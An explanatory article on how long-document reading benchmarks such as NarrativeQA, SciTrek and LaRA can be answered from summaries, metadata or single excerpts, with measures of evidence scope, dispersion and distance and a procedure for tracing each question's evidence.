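# Shortcuts in long-document reading benchmarks: answering from a summary or excerpt instead of the full text

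## What a long-document reading test measures, and what a proxy context is

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of texts and questions, with reference answers and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare how well language models read. In a long-document benchmark, the text is a whole novel, a financial report or a stack of scientific papers, and people usually take a high score to mean that a model can reason over distant parts of a long text. But for some of these questions, a plot summary, a table of metadata or one well-chosen passage is enough to produce the answer. A model that answers from such a short text has shown much less ability than people would infer from its score.

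Throughout, the *source* is the full text that a question is about.

### Questions, windows and scores

Reading tests used this format with short texts before long documents. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected more than 100,000 questions, each about a single Wikipedia paragraph. In their opening example, the paragraph describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". The reader has to find the phrase and recognize that "under" marks a cause. The team labelled 192 of the questions by hand and found that only 13.6% required combining several sentences.

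A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while producing a response. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text on which the model trained. The distinction matters here because a model may have learned a synopsis of a famous novel in training even when its window doesn't contain one. Developers measure windows in tokens, the units into which a model splits text. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to a University of New Mexico guide, so a 100,000-word novel takes up about 133,000 tokens. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) notes that both proprietary and open-weight models now accept up to a million tokens, so the novel fits several times over.

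When a source doesn't fit in the model's context window, or reading all of it costs too much, developers use retrieval. Software ranks passages by their similarity to a query and gives the model only the best few, so the model that writes the answer never reads the full text. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) used SQuAD's questions without their paragraphs, so the system had to search about five million Wikipedia articles for the answers.

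Scoring is simple for multiple-choice questions, where accuracy is the share that the model gets right. Free answers need some comparison with a reference:

- Exact match gives credit only if the answer and the reference are the same string. SQuAD's version ignores punctuation and articles.
- Word-overlap scores give partial credit. SQuAD's F1 treats both answers as unordered bags of words and balances the share of the model's words that appear in the reference against the share of the reference's words that the model produced. ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, devised for summaries, uses the longest run of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed.
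- A judging model is a second language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer, and marks the answer right or wrong.

All of these methods make mistakes. People answering SQuAD's questions scored only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, mostly because they worded the same answer differently, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Overlap scores can also give credit to wrong answers. In Lin's own example, "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5 against the reference "police killed the gunman", although it reverses who killed whom. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods with human verdicts on 1,288 answers and found an average correlation of 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judging model. The gap was smaller in *ListQA* (2026), where a judging model agreed with people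 on 92.8% of 3,313 list items and a simple word-overlap threshold agreed on 89.3%. Exact match is still the more common choice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact match and 17.1% used a judging model.

These scoring rules all compare an answer with a reference, and none records which text the model used to reach it. With a better rule, we can judge more reliably whether an answer is right, but we still can't tell how the model arrived at it. Ho and colleagues even found that models used as judges often did best without seeing the passage.

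### Length, amount and distance

The usual label for these tests, "long-context", describes how much text goes in, not how much of it a question needs. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) object to the label for this reason in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* They compare three questions about the Wikipedia entry for New York City. Finding the city's population takes one easily found snippet. Counting the syllables in the entry takes every word of it, but no searching. Determining whether the city elected its mayor before or after Hurricane Sandy takes at least two snippets from different parts of the page.

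So there are three quantities to keep apart:

- the length of the source, *L*;
- the amount of text needed, *S*, which is the total length of the passages on which the answer depends;
- the evidence distance, *H*, which is how far apart those passages lie, counting from the start of the earliest to the end of the last.

Qin and colleagues turn these into two ratios. Scope is *S* / *L*, the share of the source that the question needs. Dispersion is (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*), the share of all the unneeded text that lies between the first and last needed passages. It is 0 when the evidence forms a single block and 1 when the evidence reaches from the first word of the source to the last. (Goldman and colleagues use "dispersion" more loosely, for how hard the information is to find. That also takes in obscure wording, and how many places in the document repeat the same fact.)

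Qin and colleagues assembled 6,550 questions from 17 existing datasets, with a median context of 103,000 tokens, about the length of a book. The median scope was 0.66%, meaning that the typical question depends on well under a hundredth of its text. The share strictly needed is probably smaller, because their annotation often widens a passage to its whole paragraph or table.

Length and distance also seem to affect models differently. Qin and colleagues ran four models on the full contexts and estimated how the expected score changes as a context goes from fairly short to fairly long for its dataset. The score fell by 1.13 percentage points when the evidence was close together and by 2.01 when it was far apart. These effects are small, and they come from comparing different questions, not from moving the evidence around within one text. Still, they are a reason not to treat a long input as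 a stand-in for evidence that is far apart.

*CRAwLeR* (2026), a test of retrieval from legal texts, applies the distinction to its own datasets. According to the paper, they trivially qualify as long-context by input size. They also qualify by dispersion, but not by scope, because a system only has to retrieve one target chunk.

### The proxy context

A proxy context for a question *q* about a source *C* is a text *C′* that is far shorter than the source, |*C′*| ≪ |*C*|, but still contains enough to derive the correct answer *a*. This definition follows *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (Li, Saparina and colleagues, 2026), which uses such texts to train models.

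Read literally, the definition is too broad, because a note containing only the answer would count as a proxy for any question. Benchmark makers should worry about the proxies a model might actually come across, such as a published synopsis, a paper's abstract, a list of authors and references, or a late chapter in which one character retells the story to another. In the limiting case, *C′* is empty and the model answers from what it learned in training.

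Proxies also differ in how much work they save the reader. An excerpt puts the needed passages together, so the reader no longer has to find them but still has to connect them. A summary may already state the connection.

### One novel, read two ways

Suppose a novel has 100,000 words in 40 chapters of equal length. In chapter 2, a stranger with two fingers missing from his left hand leaves an infant, Clara, at a ferry house without giving his name. In chapter 30, Judge Rehn, by then a familiar character, takes off his gloves at dinner, and his left hand is missing the same two fingers. Nobody at the table remarks on it. The test question is "Who left Clara at the ferry house?" and the reference answer is "Judge Rehn".

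Suppose there is also a 600-word encyclopaedia-style plot summary that includes this sentence: "Years later Clara learns that Judge Rehn, whose left hand lacks two fingers, is the stranger who once left her at the ferry house."

If each of the two passages in the novel runs to 150 words, the quantities look like this:

| | Novel | Plot summary |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 100,000 words | 600 words |
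| Amount needed | 300 words | 24 words |
| Evidence distance | 71,000 words | 24 words |
| Scope | 0.3% | 4% |
| Dispersion | 0.71 | 0 |

Now suppose that a model with no prior exposure to the novel or anything written about it reads the book and answers "Judge Rehn". It could have guessed correctly, since a novel has a limited cast and a prominent older man is a reasonable choice. If it didn't guess, it had to match a detail in chapter 2 with another some 70,000 words later and draw a conclusion that neither passage contains. The answer would then be evidence of long-range reasoning, which means combining distant pieces of evidence in the source to reach an answer.

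Suppose another model reads only the summary and also answers "Judge Rehn". It needed only one sentence to answer, so the answer is evidence that it can follow a relative clause.

Both answers get full marks under exact match, F1, ROUGE-L and any competent judging model.

A proxy can be available even when the benchmark supplies the whole novel and no summary. If the novel is well known, the model's training text may have included the synopsis. If Clara tells her brother the whole story in one paragraph of chapter 38, a retrieval system that fetches that paragraph will do as well as a reader of the entire book. And if the question writers worked from the summary, as they did for NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about books and film scripts, the questions will tend to cover what the summary covers.

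A model that has memorized a synopsis of the novel may still answer by connecting the two chapters in the text it was given. But it could also answer correctly from the synopsis alone, so a correct answer doesn't show which it did.

### Shortcuts, and the inference under test

The easy way is called a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the term in machine learning, and used it to group a range of failures that researchers had been describing under older names such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect". The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails when the cow stands somewhere else, because it had come to rely on the grass. Another is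 a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's usual rate. The paper also mentions systems that answer questions about a film without access to it, which is the example closest to the case of the novel.

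Geirhos and colleagues mainly discuss shortcuts that a network learns from skewed training data and that fail when the data change. For reading tests, the term needs a slightly wider meaning. Here a shortcut is any way to reach the right answer without using the ability that the benchmark's makers say they are measuring, whether the model learned the shortcut in training or the test material allows it. Geirhos and colleagues also propose that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result equally well, and this rule applies here unchanged.

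Social scientists call an ability of this kind a construct, meaning that it can't be measured directly the way a person's height can (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). A benchmark instead sets a task and a scoring rule, and it has construct validity if the score supports claims about the ability. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence about their construct validity.

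A high score on questions about a long text shows that a model can reason across a long text only if the questions depend on passages that lie far apart and the model had no shorter way to reach the answers. A long source does not guarantee either condition.

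## How the writing of questions creates a proxy

Whoever writes a question has to know the answer, so the text they worked from is enough to answer the question. If that text is much shorter than the source, it is a proxy context for the question, even if the benchmark never distributes it.

For the ferry-house novel, a question writer working from the 600-word plot summary will naturally ask who left Clara at the ferry house. A writer with only chapter 2 can't ask that, because the chapter doesn't give the name, but can ask how many fingers the stranger is missing. A writer with a table of chapter titles and word counts might ask which chapter is the longest. A benchmark could pair all three questions with the full 100,000-word text, and they would look like the same kind of test.

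Benchmark makers have good reasons for working from short texts. Mostly, long ones take too long to read.

### Plot summaries

NarrativeQA is the best-known benchmark of summary-written questions, meaning questions that a person or a model composes from a summary of the source. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, describe how they made it:

1. They collected books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and film scripts from the web.
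2. They matched each story by title with a plot summary on Wikipedia. Annotators checked the pairs, to catch cases such as a book matched with the summary of its film. This left 1,567 stories, about half of them books. (The paper's tables add up to 1,572.)
3. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, received a summary and never saw the story. Each wrote ten questions with answers. This came to about 30 per summary and 46,765 in all.
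4. The instructions told the workers to imagine that they were testing students who had read the full story but not the summary. They had to use their own words, and the site blocked copying. Yes/no questions and questions about the author or actors were off limits.
5. Annotators then judged whether each question was answerable from the summary, and supplied a second answer if it was. All but 2.3% of the questions passed.

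Kočiský and colleagues chose this procedure partly because writing questions from whole novels wasn't feasible, and partly to get better questions. In earlier datasets, a single sentence of the document was enough to answer most questions, and they suspected that this was largely due to how the questions were written. Someone with a paragraph in view tends to turn one of its sentences into a question. Workers who never see the story can't do this with its sentences.

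So the method protects against answering from a single local passage, but not against answering from the summary. The check in step 5 confirmed that the summary was sufficient for nearly every question, and no step required anyone to answer from the story. Even the paper's human scores come from people who had read only summaries. The summaries average about 650 tokens, roughly a hundredth of the stories' average of about 60,000.

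The wording of the answers also follows the summaries. About 44% of the answers appear word for word in the summary and only about 30% in the story, even though the story is some 90 times as long and so is much more likely to contain a short phrase by chance.

Moskvichev and Mai (2023), in *NarrativeXL*, object that a dataset made this way can't test comprehension beyond knowledge of the summary. They are right about coverage, because no question will cover a subplot that the summary omits, even though someone who has read the book will remember it. But the questions can still be hard for a reader who has the story but not the summary, as the question about Clara shows.

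### Scene summaries written by a model

Moskvichev and Mai's own dataset uses summaries that leave out much less. They cut 1,500 works of fiction from Project Gutenberg into chunks of about 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words, and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, summarize each one. That gave about 150 scene summaries per book, where NarrativeQA had a single plot summary. From these they generated 990,595 questions, of two kinds:

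- Read-along questions (726,803) interrupt the book partway through and ask which of several scenes has occurred so far. The wrong options describe later scenes from the same book, scenes from other books with the names changed, or versions of a scene that GPT-3.5 rewrote to keep the setting but change the events. There is also a "None of the above" option.
- Reconstruction questions (263,792) present a summary that misreports the events and ask the model to correct it.

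The true and false summaries cost about $0.30 per book, compared with about $50 to pay a person $10 an hour to read the book for five hours. The method also makes obscure books usable. Many of the 1,500 have no Wikipedia page, review or summary that Moskvichev and Mai could readily find. Because they know which chunk each summary came from, they also know how far back the relevant scene lies when a read-along question comes up. They call this distance the retention demand, and it averages 31,931 words.

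Retention demand differs from evidence distance. A scene can lie 30,000 words back and still be a single block of 500 words, which a model can recognize without connecting it to other parts of the text. Exceptions include questions where the right choice is "None of the above", because the model has to rule out a match anywhere in the text so far. Another exception is the 19,681 reconstruction questions that use summaries of longer stretches, up to a whole book.

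Moskvichev and Mai intended the dataset to train and test memory, and none of this is a defect for that purpose. They expect that software that scanned a book scene by scene could answer many of the questions, and they don't think this undermines the dataset. It becomes a problem if someone cites a score on the dataset as evidence of long-range reasoning.

Using a model to write the wrong options can also create a proxy inside the question. Moskvichev and Mai trained BERT, a small language model, on the questions with rewritten scenes and gave it the answer options but none of the book. The best of five runs got 52.4% right, compared with 16.7% for guessing among six options. GPT-3.5's invented scenes evidently differ in some consistent way from its summaries of real ones. Wrong options taken from later chapters and other books don't have this problem, because the same process produced them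 and the right answer.

### Metadata

For *SciTrek*, Li, Gurung and colleagues (2025) worked from small databases, which are even more condensed than summaries. They took 662 scientific articles from Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic papers, and placed them end to end in sets of 64,000 to a million tokens. They then built a database for each set. One table lists the articles, with details such as title, word count and number of references. Another lists the authors in order, and a third records which articles in the set cite which.

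Each question starts as a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. One example from the paper goes like this:

1. A person writes a template that selects the reference count of every article with a given number of authors.
2. Software fills in a value that suits the set, here two authors, to give `SELECT reference_count FROM articles WHERE author_count = 2`.
3. The database runs the query and returns 16, which becomes the reference answer.
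4. A language model turns the query into English: "How many references do articles with exactly two authors have?"
5. The model translates the English back into SQL. The question survives only if the new query returns the same result as the old one.

This produced a valid question within ten attempts for 82.9% of the pairings of a query with a set. The test set has 2,121 questions.

This method is appealing because nobody has to read a million tokens, and anyone can check an answer by rerunning the query. The makers can produce longer sets as context windows grow, or new ones when old questions leak into training data. The SQL also specifies which operations a question requires, which helps show where a model went wrong. Li and colleagues concede that the questions concern surface details and that people wouldn't naturally ask some of them, but they argue that a model that can't keep track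 of author lists is unlikely to succeed at deeper analysis.

The proxy here is the set of tables, which average about 2,000 tokens. As with NarrativeQA, the human check used the proxy, because a million tokens is too much for anyone to review. Three people answered each of 120 sample questions from the tables, and for 83.3% of the questions at least two of them gave the database's answer. The team corrected the tables by hand where they differed from the articles, so the check has some connection to the source.

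In SciTrek, the evidence is spread more widely than in the other datasets. To find the highest number of authors on any article, a model that has only the articles must find every author list, from the first article to the last, so the dispersion is close to 1. The tables bring this evidence together and remove much of the counting, because they store finished counts. For sets of 128,000 tokens, OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the paper, got 87.8% of the answers right from the tables and 46.5% from the articles.

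### Single segments of text

Another option is to give the question writer only a piece of the original text. *LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method for 2,326 questions about novels, financial statements and sets of academic papers. Its aim was to find out when retrieval does as well as giving a model the whole document. People wrote a few seed questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote more in the same style, and people checked samples. If too few passed, the team revised the seeds and prompts and tried again.

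LaRA's "location" questions ask for a stated fact, and its "reasoning" questions ask for an inference or a calculation. For both, GPT-4o saw one segment of about 10,000 tokens at a time. Li and colleagues give three reasons:

- GPT-4o wrote more accurate questions from short texts.
- When it had the whole document, the answers clustered near the beginning and the end.
- With segments, the makers know where each answer lies and can test whether its position affects the score.

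These reasons are sensible. The second also implies that giving the question-writing model the entire source may not prevent local questions, because a model given a whole novel may still write questions from the opening and closing pages.

But GPT-4o can't connect a passage with another that it hasn't seen. Everything needed to answer one of these questions lies inside one segment, so the evidence distance *H* is at most about 10,000 tokens. LaRA's longer documents average about 95,000 tokens, and dispersion can never exceed *H* / *L*, so for these questions it is at most about 0.1, however hard the reasoning is. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to calculate how much a company's total assets grew in a quarter, and both figures it needs come from the same segment. The prompt for location questions about financial statements is stricter, and requires the answer to be explicit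 in "a single contiguous segment".

For a third type, the comparison question, GPT-4o received two segments, and the prompt for financial statements required each to supply something essential. The scores differ in the way one would expect. Li and colleagues tested eleven models, once with the whole document and once with five retrieved passages of 600 tokens each. The table shows the average advantage of the whole document, in percentage points:

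| | Documents up to 32,000 tokens | Documents up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.1 | −5.3 |
| Reasoning | 4.7 | −1.4 |
| Comparison | 15.2 | 14.3 |

On location questions, models did at least as well on average with 3,000 well-chosen tokens as with the whole document. But the averages include weak models that handle long inputs poorly. GPT-4o still did better on location questions about longer documents when given the whole document (87.7%) than when given retrieved passages (82.2%).

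The comparison gap, too, reflects more than distance. Li and colleagues found that some of these questions describe only one side of the comparison, or describe both in abstract terms, so a similarity search misses a passage needed for the answer. Their procedure also doesn't require the two segments to be far apart.

### Readers of the whole work

The obvious alternative is to employ people who have read the full text. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. The task is to judge whether an invented backstory for a character in a novel is consistent with the book. Four annotators labelled the backstories, working only on books they had read several times, and they had to consult the text as they went.

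The result was 795 items about 40 characters in 13 books. Labelling took about ten minutes per item, or more than 130 hours in total, not counting the time spent reading the books. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the backstories, and the annotators only judged them. NarrativeXL has more than a thousand times as many questions.

In return, the makers get labels that don't derive from any one short text. Someone who knows the whole book can notice that a backstory makes a character's later behaviour unreasonable, even if no single sentence contradicts it. Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the items need evidence from several parts of the book. That figure matches the share of items that the annotators did not label as contradicting a specific detail (701 of 795). It therefore seems to count every consistent backstory as needing such evidence, on the assumption that a reader must check the whole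 story to rule out a conflict. The assumption is reasonable, but relying on it isn't the same as tracing the passages needed for each item.

Using readers doesn't remove the problem completely. A reader's memory of a novel is itself a kind of summary, so questions written from memory will favour the parts that people remember. This is a good reason to make annotators go back to the book. People who have read a book several times are also easier to find if the book is famous. *The Count of Monte Cristo* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* are both among the 13, and models are likely to have learned a lot about them in training. Yu and colleagues rely on the backstories being new, so that no model could have been trained on them.

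### How a model gets the proxy

There are four main ways for a model under test to get the proxy when nobody hands it over.

**Memory.** A model may well have seen summaries of NarrativeQA's stories in training, because the dataset includes only stories that had a plot summary on Wikipedia. Moskvichev and Mai point out that such summaries mostly exist for popular works, which people also discuss at length in reviews and on social networks. The LaRA paper infers from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 100% accuracy on NarrativeQA that the questions or the stories were probably in its training data. That may be true, but a model that read the stories perfectly would also score 100%.

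The way Li and colleagues built LaRA provides better evidence. To disguise the novels, they replaced the characters' names, which first required working out which names and nicknames belonged to the same person. They found that GPT-4o could do this from the novel's title and a list of names, without the text. Replacing the names removes one cue, but the plot stays the same, and a model that recognizes it may still recall a synopsis. Memory probably helps less with SciTrek, where a model would have to recall exact counts for every article in an arbitrary set.

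A model with a search tool can look up the page that the workers used to write their questions. *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark on full-length novels, used Wikipedia pages to write questions and withheld them during testing, which works only if the model can't go online. Anyone can also get the titles, authors and reference lists behind SciTrek's tables from Semantic Scholar. Search is less useful when nobody has published the answer. On PRELUDE, Yu and colleagues found that commercial web-research systems did worse than models given passages retrieved from the book.

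The proxy can be part of the input. In the simplest case, a question is written from a single segment, and the model only has to find that segment. Some documents also contain condensed versions of themselves, such as an abstract, a set of headings or an informative title. Moskvichev and Mai checked their Project Gutenberg books by hand and found that many, especially the influential ones, included prefaces discussing the contents, or blurbs and summaries. They removed this material from NarrativeXL. They say NarrativeQA was not filtered this way and call it "self-contaminated" to an extent, but they don't estimate how many questions this affects.

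An excerpt from the input can be a much worse proxy than the one the question writer used. Li and colleagues trained a small model on different stand-ins for SciTrek's articles. With short descriptions of the metadata, averaging 659 tokens, it answered 91.5% of the questions correctly. With the titles, authors and reference lists as they appear in the articles, which came to 20,344 tokens, it answered 24.6% correctly. Both versions contain the information the questions need, and Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the longer version's lack of structure. Another likely reason is that the descriptions include the number of authors and references for each article, while a model given the raw lists has to count them.

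**Notes.** A model can also produce the proxy itself, by taking notes as it reads and then answering from the notes.

The likely route depends on what the question writer worked from:

| What the writer worked from | Resulting proxy | Likely route to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A plot summary (NarrativeQA) | The summary, about 650 tokens | Memory of a summary or of discussions of the work; web search; a preface or blurb in the book file |
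| A model's summaries of scenes (NarrativeXL) | One scene summary, or the scene of about 500 words behind it | The scene itself in the input; notes on each scene |
| Metadata (SciTrek) | Tables of about 2,000 tokens | Title pages and reference lists in the input; an academic search service; notes in the form of a table |
| One segment (LaRA, location and reasoning) | The segment, about 10,000 tokens, or a passage in it | The passage itself in the input, which retrieval can often find |
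| Two segments (LaRA, comparison) | The two relevant passages together | The passages themselves in the input, if retrieval finds both |
| Knowledge of the whole work (PRELUDE) | No ready-made text | Memory of the book and of commentary on it, if the book is famous |

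## Why a question written from a summary may still need distant passages

If someone wrote a question from a plot summary, the summary is enough to answer it. A reader who has only the source might need a single sentence from it or two passages half a book apart, or the source might not contain the answer at all.

### How much of a novel one summary sentence covers

Writers shorten a novel into a summary partly by leaving events out and partly by merging events that are far apart. In the ferry-house summary, the sentence about Judge Rehn combines events from chapters 2 and 30. Someone can turn that sentence into a question without any long-range reasoning because the summary's writer has already connected the two chapters. A reader who has only the novel must make that connection again to answer the question.

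In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how common this is. They matched each sentence in the Wikipedia plot summaries of 150 novels to the chapters it describes. The novels average 32 chapters and about 147,000 tokens, and the summaries average 38.5 sentences, so each sentence covers nearly 4,000 tokens of the novel on average. Each sentence matched an average of 1.95 chapters.

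This fits the mechanism, but an average of about two chapters is weaker evidence than it looks. The two chapters may be adjacent, or they may describe the same event, so that either one is enough. A few broad sentences could also raise the average while most sentences match a single chapter. In addition, a language model did the matching, and it scored 80 out of 100 on F1 against human labels for four of the novels.

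About 9% of the sentences matched no chapter. Hicke and colleagues found that these often supply context the novel doesn't state, such as the year it is set in. A question written from such a sentence may have no supporting evidence in the novel.

We can't tell how far apart a question's evidence is in the full text just because someone wrote the question from a summary. We have to find the passages in the source that the answer depends on.

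### The tracing procedure

The procedure needs the question, the reference answer and the full source. For the question of who left Clara at the ferry house, it goes like this:

1. List the facts that lead from the question to the answer. Here there are three: a stranger left Clara at the ferry house, the stranger lacked two fingers on his left hand, and Judge Rehn lacks the same two fingers.
2. Find every passage that states or implies each fact, including repetitions. Chapter 2 supplies the first two facts and chapter 30 supplies the third. If Clara tells her brother the whole story in chapter 38, that paragraph supplies all of them.
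3. Take the smallest sufficient set, meaning a set of passages that supports the answer and from which no passage can be dropped. If there are several such sets, take the one that spans the least text, because a model can answer from any of them.
4. Test the set. Give a reader only those passages and see whether the answer follows, then remove each passage in turn and see whether the answer stops following.
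5. Measure the evidence distance of the set, and its dispersion if sources of different lengths are to be compared.
6. Check what the question and the title give away. Cross those facts off the list and repeat steps 3 to 5 with the rest.

In symbols, if *H*(*E*) is the evidence distance of a set of passages *E*, the evidence distance of a question *q* is

*H*(*q*) = min *H*(*E*), taken over all sets *E* that are sufficient to answer *q*.

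Evidence distance depends heavily on marking only the minimum evidence needed to answer the question. The distance for Clara's question would be 71,000 words without the retelling in chapter 38, but the retelling reduces it to the length of one paragraph. An annotator who marked every relevant passage would include chapters 2, 30 and 38 and report a distance of about 90,000 words. Marking the retelling along with the other passages would hardly change the scope, since it adds only a paragraph to the evidence, but it would make a local question look like one of the most demanding in the benchmark.

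Step 2 is the most laborious, and someone who only searches a novel for the words of a summary will probably miss much of the evidence. Hicke and colleagues tried two simple ways of matching summary sentences to chapters, one based on shared words and one on numerical representations of meaning. These methods scored 22 and 25 on F1, while language models that read the chapters scored between 70 and 88. Part of the gap arises because the simple methods could pick only one chapter per sentence.

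Qin and colleagues provide an example of the first half of step 4. Where a dataset came without marked evidence, they had a model answer each question three times from the collected passages alone, and kept the question only if all three answers were correct. They did not remove passages to see which ones were necessary, and they say that their evidence sets are not necessarily minimal. This omission probably affects distance more than scope. They report that only 11% of their questions have all their evidence in one block and that the median dispersion of the others is 0.39, but some of that spread may come from passages the answer doesn't need.

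The tester in step 4 should not know the book. A model that remembers the plot will answer correctly from any set of passages, so an insufficient set will look sufficient and a necessary passage will look redundant. Qin and colleagues reduced this problem by first discarding questions that a model could answer without any text.

The distance between the first and last passages can also mislead when a question needs many passages. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, also records the mean distance between pairs of evidence pages. If nine of the ten pages needed are next to each other at the start of a report and the tenth is 200 pages later, the span is about 200 pages. The mean distance between pairs is only a little over 40, because most pairs are within the opening cluster. The two measures are the same when a question needs only two passages, so the mean is worth calculating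 mainly for questions that count or compare many items.

Tracing a random sample of 100 questions from a benchmark is enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what share of its questions need distant passages.

### Three published examples

Kočiský and colleagues published three NarrativeQA questions with the relevant extracts from both the summary and the story. They chose these questions as representative of a small set they had annotated by hand, and they argue that the examples show that answering requires larger parts of the story.

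The strongest candidate for long-range reasoning is a question about the script of *Jacob's Ladder*. It asks for the "fatal injury" that "ultimately leads to his death", and the answer is a bayonet wound to the gut. Early in the script, an attacker drives a bayonet into Jacob's stomach. At the end, a doctor in a field hospital in Vietnam gives up on him and a nurse pulls a sheet over his head. Kočiský and colleagues point out that the reader learns only in this last scene that the wound was lethal, and cite this as evidence of "extremely long temporal dependencies".

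The list has three facts: someone stabbed Jacob in the stomach, Jacob died, and the wound killed him. The two scenes that supply them are almost a whole script apart. But the reader already knows from the question that Jacob dies from an injury, so they only have to find the injury, and the early scene describes eight inches of blade going into his stomach. After step 6, the evidence distance shrinks from most of the script to one scene.

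The ending could still matter if the script gives Jacob other serious injuries, because a reader would then have to work out which injury killed him, and the early scene alone wouldn't settle that. Checking for other injuries would mean listing every injury in the script, and the published extracts aren't enough to do that. The question may therefore need distant passages, but the example doesn't establish that it does.

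The second example is from the novella *Armageddon 2419 A.D.* The question is in what year Rogers awoke from his deep slumber, and the answer is 2419. In the extract, the narrator explains that he lived his first 29 years between 1898 and 1927 and "the other fifty-two since 2419", and that he spent the gap in suspended animation. The reader has to make a small inference, that "since 2419" gives the year of waking, but everything needed to make it is in one paragraph. The year is also in the title, so a model that sees the title, in the prompt or on the first page of the book file, can answer without reading further.

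The third question, from the script of *Ghostbusters II*, is how Oscar is related to Dana. The summary states that Dana has had a son, Oscar, but the script extract never does. Dana sets the brakes on a baby buggy, and a man named Frank makes faces at the nine-month-old Oscar inside it and tells her, "That's a good-looking kid you got there, Ms. Barrett." The reader has to infer from Frank's compliment that the baby is hers, and from the stage direction that the baby is a boy. A question written from a single sentence of the script would be unlikely to require this understanding of dialogue, but the evidence distance is a few lines.

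None of these three questions clearly requires the reader to combine distant passages, but three is a very small sample. Kočiský and colleagues examined more questions by hand, using those written for three film scripts. They reported that most need a segment at least several paragraphs long, and that some need several segments spread across the story, but they didn't publish counts. Only the second finding is evidence that questions need distant passages, because a segment of several paragraphs is still a single block.

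Their examples do make a good case that a question can be much harder to answer from the source than from the summary, even when its evidence lies in one place. In *Ghostbusters II* especially, a question that is trivial to answer from the summary requires inference from the script.

### Questions with no evidence in the book

Sometimes tracing finds no passage, most simply because the benchmark paired the questions with the wrong text. For *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) checked all 177 books in NarrativeQA's test set by hand and found 8 whose summary belonged to a different text, errors that NarrativeQA's annotators had missed. Those 8 books account for 320 questions, or 6% of the test questions about books. Evidence distance is undefined for these questions, and a model that gives the reference answer must have got it from somewhere other than the supplied text.

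Bonomo and colleagues made a cleaner version of the test set. They removed the mismatched books, along with 20 plays and 11 non-narrative books, which left 138 books and 4,223 questions. They then deleted 125 duplicate questions and used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to find and correct errors in the remaining questions and answers. The process changed 1,608 questions or their answers, 38% of the 4,223. In 308 cases the model had rewritten both the question and an answer. Two annotators found that only 65% of such corrections were right, compared with about 95% when the model had changed only one of the two, so Bonomo and colleagues dropped all 308. The final test set has 3,785 questions.

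The annotators found that many of the model's changes to acceptable questions were harmless rewordings, so the 38% is not an error rate. But some errors were serious. One question asked why a new ship came from Liverpool, when in the summary it was a new crew. Another asked how a character chose to travel, and one of its two reference answers was "All of the undergraduate students."

For tracing, it matters more that Bonomo and colleagues checked individual questions against the summary rather than the book. Their guidelines require that a question be answerable "using only information present in the summary", and their prompt for Claude applied the same standard. This was a practical choice, and even with the summary, the two annotators each spent about 30 hours on a sample of 583 questions. Checking against the summary removed questions that conflicted with it, but couldn't find questions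 on which the summary and the book disagree. If a Wikipedia editor misremembered who fired a shot, the question about it will pass every check, and a model that reads the novel carefully will lose a point.

Bonomo and colleagues also argue that questions derived from summaries, unlike those written from particular paragraphs, require a model to combine information from several passages. This is plausible for a good share of the questions, for the reason described above, but they didn't trace the questions back to the books to measure how many need more than one passage.

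### What the first scores can tell us

If models answer a set of questions well from the summaries but badly from the full stories, the evidence isn't necessarily scattered through the stories. Kočiský and colleagues ran this comparison in 2018. Their results are dated, since the models were far weaker than current ones and couldn't take in a whole book, but they clearly show why we can't infer scattered evidence from the difference in scores.

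For the full stories, the models used retrieval, with passages of about 200 words. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on the test questions, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | From summaries | From stories |
|---|---|---|
| Span model, which copies a run of words from the text | 36.30 | 6.22 |
| Attention Sum Reader, which picks one word at a time from the text | 22.26 | 14.02 |
| Best-matching span, chosen with the answer known | 59.92 | 49.94 |
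| Model with no text at all | 13.15 | 13.15 |

The span model lost 30 points when it moved from summaries to stories, and scored below a model that had read nothing. Scattered evidence might explain why a model learns nothing useful from the passages, but not why the span model did worse than it would have by ignoring them, so something else was also going wrong.

The search was one thing that went wrong. The question about Oscar and Dana contains two names that recur throughout the script, so looking for passages similar to the question does little to find the scene with the buggy. Kočiský and colleagues found the search difficult even for people who didn't know the story. They had also selected the training passages using the reference answer as the query, while in testing the software had only the question, so the models were trained on better passages than they later received. If the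 search misses the right passage, the score falls equally whether the evidence was in one place or in ten.

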